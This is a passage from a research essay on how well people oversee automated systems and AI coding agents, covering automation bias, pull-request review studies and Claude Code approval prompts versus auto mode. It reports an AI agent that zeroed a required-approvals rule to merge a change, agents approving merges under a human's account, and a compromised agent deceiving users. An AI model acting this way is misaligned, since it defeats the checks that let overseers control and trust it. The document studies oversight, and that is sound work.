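The low-prevalence effect differs from the vigilance decrement. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, classic vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A code change waiting for approval also stays available for inspection, unlike a short dip in pressure. Giving an engineer unlimited time to review the change would solve the problem of brief signals but might not remove the low-prevalence effect.

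Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* suggests that people may want more evidence before they report a target and may stop searching too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

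Wanting more evidence can be sensible, as the signal detection model from the hypothetical plant shows. The operator there had a sensitivity, s, of about 2.307. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, they should stop a component only when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a faulty component as from a sound one, where

β = (1 − q)/q × (cost of a false stop ÷ cost of a miss)

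and the resulting catch rate is

d = Φ(s/2 − ln β / s)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a rate. The table gives the catch rate of an operator who follows this rule perfectly.

| Fault rate q | Catch rate if a miss costs the same as a false stop | Catch rate if a miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 56% |

The operator's skill is the same throughout the table. If both kinds of error cost the same, better tests that cut the fault rate from 5% to 0.5% would lower the catch rate from 45% to 13%, even if the operator's attention never lapsed. The plant would still be better off, with about 4 missed faults per 1,000 components instead of 27. But the operator would contribute less to safety, and any catch rate the company had measured before improving its tests would be out of date.

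### When checking less is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki made a more general version of this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with several things to watch cannot watch all of them at once, and should give the least attention to whatever goes wrong least often. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults, so a miss does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often an ideal operator would check and then show that the real one checked less.

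Suppose a check costs $20 of an engineer's time and catches 60% of faults, and a missed fault costs $5,000. If q is the fault rate, checking a component saves money when q × 0.6 × $5,000 is more than $20, which means q is above about 0.67%. Skipping checks is therefore complacent at a fault rate of 5%, but saves the company money at 0.2%.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this reasoning to earlier results from a flight simulation. In its model, the best pattern of checking didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, which looks like complacency, but they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less so. This conclusion depends on the penalties the researchers assigned to checking and to missing something,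 which is a weakness of any such model.

The objection depends on the operator knowing the fault rate, so it can't be applied unchanged to automatic deployment. When a plant replaces its control policies every few weeks, its operators have a record of how earlier policies behaved, but the next one may be different. Checking components also shows operators whether the fault rate has changed. An operator who stops checking because the last 50 policies were sound won't find out that the program has started producing bad ones until they cause damage.

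Some of the experimental evidence points to bias rather than reasonable reliance. The aided students in Skitka's experiment underestimated the aid's reliability, so they believed they had more reason to check than they did. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, and skipping checks did not visibly improve their joystick work. The students who opened every reading had already spent most of the effort of checking. Someone who relies reasonably on a machine should know what they have not checked. The students who reported a normal nitrogen flow did not, though saving mental effort may have been sensible after 18 correct diagnoses. The pilots who remembered indicators that never appeared are even clearer evidence of bias.

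Other evidence fits both explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This could reflect bias, or a decision that a small error wasn't worth the trouble. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors, which would be reasonable only if their attitude reflected how accurate the suggestions were.

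### People who caught the errors

People did much better in the child-welfare study that Green accepts as contrary evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examined a hotline where workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse deserve an investigation. A tool showed them a risk score for each call, and some scores were wrong. When the displayed score was too low, workers sent calls for investigation more often than that score alone would suggest.

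Later decisions supported the workers who handled the calls. Social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigated calls that had displayed scores of 11 to 15 but should have scored higher. Across all investigated calls, the share that led to a new case or joined an existing one rose from 37% before the tool was introduced to 44% afterwards. Other changes at the agency could have contributed to that rise, and a social worker's decision to open a case is itself a judgment. Still, this evidence comes from workers handling real calls, and they did not simply follow the displayed score.

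*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes that this was possible because the workers could look up families' earlier contact with child welfare, which the tool had miscalculated in its inputs, and were free to act on the correct history. Their information and authority, both conditions for meaningful review, did not depend on the faulty score. An engineer who sees only a component's test results has no such independent source of information.

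Error rates vary widely across recent experiments with AI advice, and the most worrying come from mammography. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

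Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. The same paper cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. A company that replaced an AI reviewer's comments with a senior engineer's might therefore see similar deference.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a far smaller effect. It puts pure automation bias, meaning errors unlikely to have happened without the AI's input, at about 7%, while the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, perhaps because there were too few to show a difference, but it did move people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

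An older study of knee scans also found a net benefit. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that AI help raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians from 87.2% to 96.4%, and that automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The bias therefore lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with a gain of about nine from using the AI. With a worse model, the harm from automation bias could easily outweigh the benefit.

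People can still trust an AI's wrong answers when they are shown how it reached them. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the outputs of an OpenAI model that displayed its use of tools. They trusted an incorrect output, the more dangerous error, in 49 cases (23.9%) and distrusted a correct one in 5 (4.6%). They made significantly fewer of these errors overall than with a version that did not use tools, so the display may have helped.

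An AI can also mislead people when it gives no output. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians whose AI withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, so more real conditions went undetected. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance, as the operator in the control room did with an empty alarm list.

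Differences between participants probably explain some of the variation between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many earlier participants had no incentive to check. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists showed bias despite being experts on a familiar task, though radiologists in an experiment know that no patient will suffer.

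People also reject good advice, sometimes more often than they accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of their decisions and the public in 9.0%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Although the cadets showed less automation bias than the public, they were no more willing to accept correct advice. An operator who behaved like the cadets would rarely approve a faulty component because a machine recommended it, but many of their interventions would stop sound components.

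## How people review machine-written code

The simulator and clinical experiments measured how often people caught errors that researchers had planted. Software projects provide detailed records of people reviewing machine-made components during ordinary work. Most of these records come from GitHub, a website where many companies and volunteers keep their code. Contributors there usually propose a code change by submitting a *pull request*, which is open for review before anyone merges the change into the project. GitHub keeps the discussion, approvals and timestamps. AI coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now write many pull requests, so researchers can count how often a person responds. They generally don't know which pull requests contained faults, so they can't calculate what share of faults reviewers caught.

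### How often a person responds

Several studies use AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 agent-written pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They found no recorded review for 61.38% of them. Other AI agents were the only reviewers for 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

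People may pay just as little attention to human-written code in the same projects, so Duma and colleagues also compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from projects that had both. In these projects, 71.08% of the agent pull requests and 65.48% of the human ones had a review. AI agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of the reviewed agent pull requests and 52.93% of the reviewed human ones. The reviewed share of agent pull requests was 39% before the sample was restricted to these projects and 71% after. That difference is much larger than the one between agents and people, so whether a pull request gets reviewed seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code.

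People's actions in these reviews differed more. People reviewed without any AI involvement in 25% of the reviewed human pull requests and 8% of the agent ones. On agent pull requests, about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A person could give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after glancing at a failed test. Duma and colleagues also count short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, so a person can count as a reviewer without having criticised the code.

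Three other studies define an unreviewed change differently. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared AIDev with 174,567 human-written pull requests and grouped the agents' pull requests by the type of account that opened them. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a different set of projects over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects.

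| Study | What counts as unreviewed | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, same projects | no recorded participation by a person | 70% | 69% |
| Gao and colleagues | merged with no feedback except from the author or AI bots | 79% if opened from a developer's account, 2% if from a bot's | 20% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | merged with no human review | over 50% in mid-2025, about 14% by early 2026 | about 14% |
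| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | no formal review by a person other than the author | typically about 8 points higher than for other code | about 20% |

### Why the figures disagree

Figures on human review depend heavily on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer. If a bot account opens the pull request, that developer appears as a second person and their comments count as outside feedback. If they open it from their own account, GitHub treats them as the author and the same checks don't count. This probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 79% in the figures from Gao and colleagues.

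Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent pull requests had been examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests get independent review more often than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Both classifications have some merit, because the developer didn't write the code and may read it with fresh eyes, but also chose the task and wants it finished.

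AIDev dates from 2025, when agent pull requests were new. The trend that Agarwal and colleagues found suggests that many projects soon began reviewing them about as often as human ones, so the 61% figure is a poor guide to practice in late 2026. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right if projects tightened their rules while individual reviewers became more lenient.

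In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, AI pull requests are reviewed less often than others, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once. The people who produce the most machine-written code may thus be the least likely to have a colleague read it. The comparison is also less reliable because many developers leave no trace of their AI use, so some of the code counted as human-written in all these studies probably came from a machine.

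The studies agree that projects merge code faster when it is written with an agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agent pull requests several times faster than human ones. Gao and colleagues found that contributors with no earlier code in a project waited an average of 0.18 days (a little over four hours) for a merge when they had worked with an agent, compared with 3.68 days for similar contributors without one. Newcomers who worked with an agent also received less feedback than established contributors, the reverse of the pattern for human code. Quick merges could be sensible if people give agents the easy tasks, which Gao and colleagues suggest may be the case but did not test.

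A change with no comments may still have been reviewed. A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count such a change as unreviewed because they can't distinguish it in their data from one that nobody opened. The developer may also have reviewed the code on their own computer before submitting it.

### What the comments are about

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. It found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code. This may reflect closer scrutiny, but an agent that answers every remark would also lengthen the exchange. People could still be reviewing AI-written code less often, since the study leaves out every change on which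 nobody commented. Only 6,519 of the conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's code, compared with 116,874 for human code. Conversations between people about human code led to related code changes more often than conversations involving AI agents did.

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests by subject. The largest group, 38.5%, concerned what the code did and whether its logic was right. Another 14% asked for restructuring or simplification, 11.4% concerned documentation and 10.3% style. Security accounted for 2.9% of comments, but it was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests, compared with 3.1% of accepted ones.

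These themes may largely reflect what AI reviewers write about rather than what people check. Haider and Zimmermann do not say that they removed AI reviewers' comments, and Duma and colleagues found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments in the same part of AIDev. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, whereas people also asked what a change was for, discussed testing and explained how things worked.

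*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examines 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, of which 1,501 had review comments. Those 1,501 had 9,403 comments in total, but only 2,735 remained after the researchers removed comments by bots, comments by developers outside their sample, bare acknowledgements, and comments in other languages.

Human interventions don't always correct faults. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Khelifi and colleagues, who found that people intervened in a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones. Most interventions on the agents' work gave guidance, such as explaining a project's conventions. This guidance may be valuable, but a company that counted it as catching faults would overestimate its catch rate.

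Some evidence suggests that reviewers examine agent-written code more closely when the stakes are higher. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that agent pull requests affecting security drew more than twice as many comments on average as other agent pull requests. The security pull requests also took longer to review, and projects merged a smaller share of them. Security changes may be harder to get right, but even so, the lower merge rate suggests that people don't approve everything.

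### Longer looks at labelled code

An eye tracker can show what reviewers looked at even when they left no comments. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, gave 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations four short Python files to review. Human programmers had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so the quality of the code could not explain any difference in how people reviewed labelled and unlabelled passages.

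The researchers measured how long the participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest scanning. The AI label increased resting time by about a third on a six-line passage and by 60%, or 15 seconds, on a more complex 25-line passage, but made little difference on very short passages. Jump length did not change, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

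Khojah and colleagues conclude that the participants spent more time without being more thorough. This conclusion relies heavily on jump length as a measure of thoroughness. They also cite earlier work in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults, so the extra seconds may have been useful. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them.

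*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Keeping changes small and simple might therefore help a company's reviewers catch more faults than labelling AI-written code would.

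Many reviewers say they treat AI-written code differently from human-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests. The share who would block a change while doubts remained was 19.4% for human code and 43.9% for AI code. These figures are self-reported, and people don't always describe their own reviewing accurately. In the eye-tracking experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said the label had not changed their approach, but even they tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention.

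### Plans, tests and other shortcuts

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. That was often reasonable, because they split large jobs into small ones that an agent could finish quickly. The volume of code made the final review harder, and several developers said that code they hadn't written took longer to understand. Each time the agent fixed something, they also had to check that it hadn't changed anything else.

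As a shortcut, some developers agreed a detailed plan with an agent, then checked the plan instead of the code and assumed that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," said one. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code and can reveal a misunderstood task before the agent writes anything, but it can't reveal where the agent later departed from the plan. Other developers in the study complained of such departures, describing agents that went off on tangents or forgot an earlier technical decision and made a different one.

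Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would have to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product needed. Those conditions are hard to meet because tests check only the cases somebody thought of. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both could contain the same misunderstanding.

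Some developers skimmed function names, summaries or the agent's stated reasons. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had been learning for less than a month, and had reviewed every line. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed, though this helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

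These shortcuts were not universal. One developer approved every line individually because colleagues depended on someone knowing how the code worked, while another was happy to let agents run freely on prototypes, where a fault would do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary because there is more information than anyone can read. They don't have error rates for the shortcuts, and their interviewees were heavy users with generous resources who mostly gave agents small tasks.

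### Approvals without an identifiable person

A recorded approval can also mislead. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for SOC 2, a security audit that checks whether changes are authorised, tested and approved in a controlled way. It chose to require a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's before any change entered the main version of the product.

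Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges into the main version from 3 October 2026 met this rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of these cases, the change also carried signs of agent authorship, so agents had both worked on the code and submitted the approval, although the record showed two people.

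According to Manji, some of those 71 approvals passed on decisions that Manji had made, and others were left to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which.

One of the company's two engineers approved each of the other 192 merges, but that did not guarantee a purely human review either. One engineer used AI agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings before posting them. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4. A person who checks an agent's findings may catch false alarms, but will often not notice problems the agent overlooked.

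Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine, even though the automated check had passed. The child-welfare workers who caught wrong risk scores had a similar advantage because they could look up a family's history separately.

The agents could also bypass the rule. On 29 September, before the company enforced it consistently, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. In October an engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. Manji's account merged both without the fix, because GitHub counts a conditional approval as a full one.

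This example comes from one small company where agents shared their users' accounts. Manji recommends giving agents separate identities and counting only people's approvals. Nobody knows how common account sharing is, but wherever it happens, a study of GitHub records will count some agents' approvals as human reviews.

### More code for each reviewer

At Meta, the amount of code needing review has grown much faster than reviewers' capacity. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change landed by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both averages describe the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51). Reviewers working the same hours would have about a third as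 much time for each line.

The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting. These figures show that reviewers are short of time, not that they are less careful. But a long queue gives people a reason to read faster, and the experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that more errors get past review when changes are more complex. Meta has responded with a system that approves lower-risk changes without a human reviewer.

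Some of the extra work comes from pull requests that arrive without a clear rationale, proper validation or an identifiable owner. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a second paper by Rahman and colleagues from their survey, calls this work "reviewability debt". A reviewer may need hours to work out the reason for a change that an agent can produce in minutes. Respondents said they were more willing to spend time on AI-written changes that were small, had a stated purpose and came from someone who answered questions.

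### Which conditions the records can test

Authority is the easiest condition for meaningful review to check. Manji tested it by checking, for every merge, whether another account had approved the exact version merged and whether the required test had passed first. This revealed the occasions when agents had suspended the rule. The check can show that unapproved changes could not get through, but not that a person controlled the approving account.

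Timestamps can sometimes rule out a careful review but can rarely confirm one, because they only put an upper limit on how long a reviewer could have spent. If a project merges a thousand-line change a minute after it appears, nobody has read it properly on GitHub, although somebody may have read it before submission. A merge after three days is much less informative, because the reviewer may have had the change open for only two minutes.

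The records also preserve much of the information available to the reviewer, including the code, the test results and the description of the change, but not what the reviewer took in. Eye tracking provides better evidence of that, but it can't rule out the "looking but not seeing" that Manzey and colleagues found.

A reviewer's competence is even harder to judge. Earlier contributions to a project roughly indicate whether someone knows the code, but not whether they understood a particular change. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers used to have to understand unfamiliar code before they could change it successfully. Once an agent has written a change that passes its tests, a reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing that they understand it, and nothing in the process will correct them.

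Penalties for refusing a change barely appear in these data. GitHub does not record whether a manager complained about a delayed release or a reviewer feared looking slow. A company could learn something about these penalties by asking its reviewers, or by comparing refusals before and after a new productivity target. Neither method would show how many faulty changes its reviewers had approved, because that requires knowing which changes were faulty.

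## How often people catch a dangerous command they are asked to approve

Researchers can plant faults and count how many people miss, as they did in the simulator experiments. In 2026 Anthropic did this on a large scale with the permission requests of its coding agent, Claude Code.

### Why approval prompts look like a guarantee

An *approval prompt* is a request for a person to allow or refuse an action before an AI agent takes it. Many prompts concern shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the user could do on the computer, from running a test to deleting a folder. Claude Code's original settings required approval for every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls a safe default.

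Approval prompts look safe because the agent can't go on until a person answers, whereas a project can merge a pull request that nobody has read. The user can also refuse any action with one keystroke.

Meaningful review requires more than authority. The prompt may contain a single line of text, the user often answers it during other work, and refusing delays the task they want finished. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

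### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

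The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

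| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person would have added very little as a second check. Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who reached 50 prompts may instead have been quick to approve from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the planted command at random. Testers early in a session still missed about 83%, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the misses. Testers may have brought the habit of approving from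 earlier work, not understood the command, or not cared about a machine that wasn't theirs.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they refused dangerous ones about 11 percentage points more often, compared with 58 for the operator in the hypothetical plant. An earlier version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of Anthropic employees' real work, so auto mode's high catch rate probably doesn't come from blocking everything.

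### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many people are approving prompts reflexively. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence because most commands are safe.

Suppose 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. A careful user who refuses all five, along with 25 harmless ones they would rather handle differently, approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but will most likely let all five dangerous commands through. A perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.5%.

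The 97% figure also excludes every command that ran without an approval prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which can do anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users behave differently when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan. They reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. A plan describes the task, which the user understands better than anyone, and it usually comes at a natural pause. By contrast, a shell command may be one of dozens that day, in a notation the user only partly understands.

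*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between how carefully people review code and how carefully they approve actions. It surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not significant. When asked why they interrupted an agent, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These are self-reports, but they suggest that people mostly intervene over the kind of problem a plan would reveal.

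Knowing about the danger did not seem to make these developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both whether they heard of problems and how many actions they approved. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were in a hurry.

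Users rejected 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. Users also reject a plan when they want a different approach, so many of the rejected plans may have been sound, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see whether users noticed. The figure therefore doesn't establish that companies should ask people to approve plans instead of commands, as some agents already do.

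A harmless plan can also lead to a harmful command. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan to remove old branches would have looked fine, so the commands still need a separate check.

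### How far the 13.6% figure applies

The testers were not risking anything of their own, and they knew less than the project's developers would about what was normal in it. Someone protecting their own company's database might be much better at catching dangerous commands, or worse if they were close to a deadline.

Each tester was also given only one planted command, so the result can't show whether about one tester in seven is reliably careful or everyone catches about one danger in seven. A company could fix the first problem by choosing careful reviewers, but not the second. Approving the command broke nothing, so the testers could not learn from an early failure, unlike the students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

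The experiment probably also made the danger easier to spot than it is in real work, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real ones can look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks ordinary whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command like this on a single line.

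An automated checker that reads only the command has the same difficulty. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command to clear out old files and rebuild a program. Each project's build file determines what the command deletes, so it may remove only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. They tested auto mode on 682 tasks with built-in hazards, using a different company's model as the classifier. The agent caused some harm, serious or not, in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when nothing checked its commands.

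So neither the 89% nor the 13.6% is a general catch rate. In Anthropic's earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

Two smaller experiments found that people caught far more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one request, the agent had permission to send an auditor summary totals but had filled the file with raw invoices. Some volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Others saw the user's original instructions, the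 history of the file and a sentence stating what the action would do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

| Experiment | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were bad | Share of bad requests refused |
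|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | varied, over 50 for some | one per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, history and consequence shown | 12 | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 18 | 39% | 60% |

The people in the smaller experiments had little to do except judge requests, and bad requests were common. Both conditions should raise the catch rate, for the reasons that apply to vigilance and rare targets generally. The tasks also differed, so the table can't show how much each condition matters. But the two rows from Hossain and colleagues are directly comparable, and they suggest that a fuller prompt helps a great deal. Volunteers who saw the fuller prompt also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and refused more legitimate requests, 14% instead of 8%.

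Most of that improvement seems to come from simply having the facts. Volunteers who saw the same facts as a plain chronological log refused 67.5% of the bad requests, and the remaining difference of about eight points could be due to chance.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied people working on their own projects, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent did harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

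These figures fill a gap in the experiment, but auto mode was still optional, and the users who chose it may have been more experienced or given their agents different work. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may also have come from commands that a user's own rule allowed without a prompt.

The share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful could also differ between modes because the monitoring flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, including 10 seriously harmful ones that were all flagged. If the monitoring flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the monitoring flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked something. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged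 in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

Anthropic published all this to justify making auto mode the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

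The motive is a reason to repeat the experiment elsewhere, though its main finding is not unusual. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe. He also pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim to have stopped attacks hidden in web pages and files.

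Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, but this only helps if they read more carefully than the testers did.

### Attention as a limited budget

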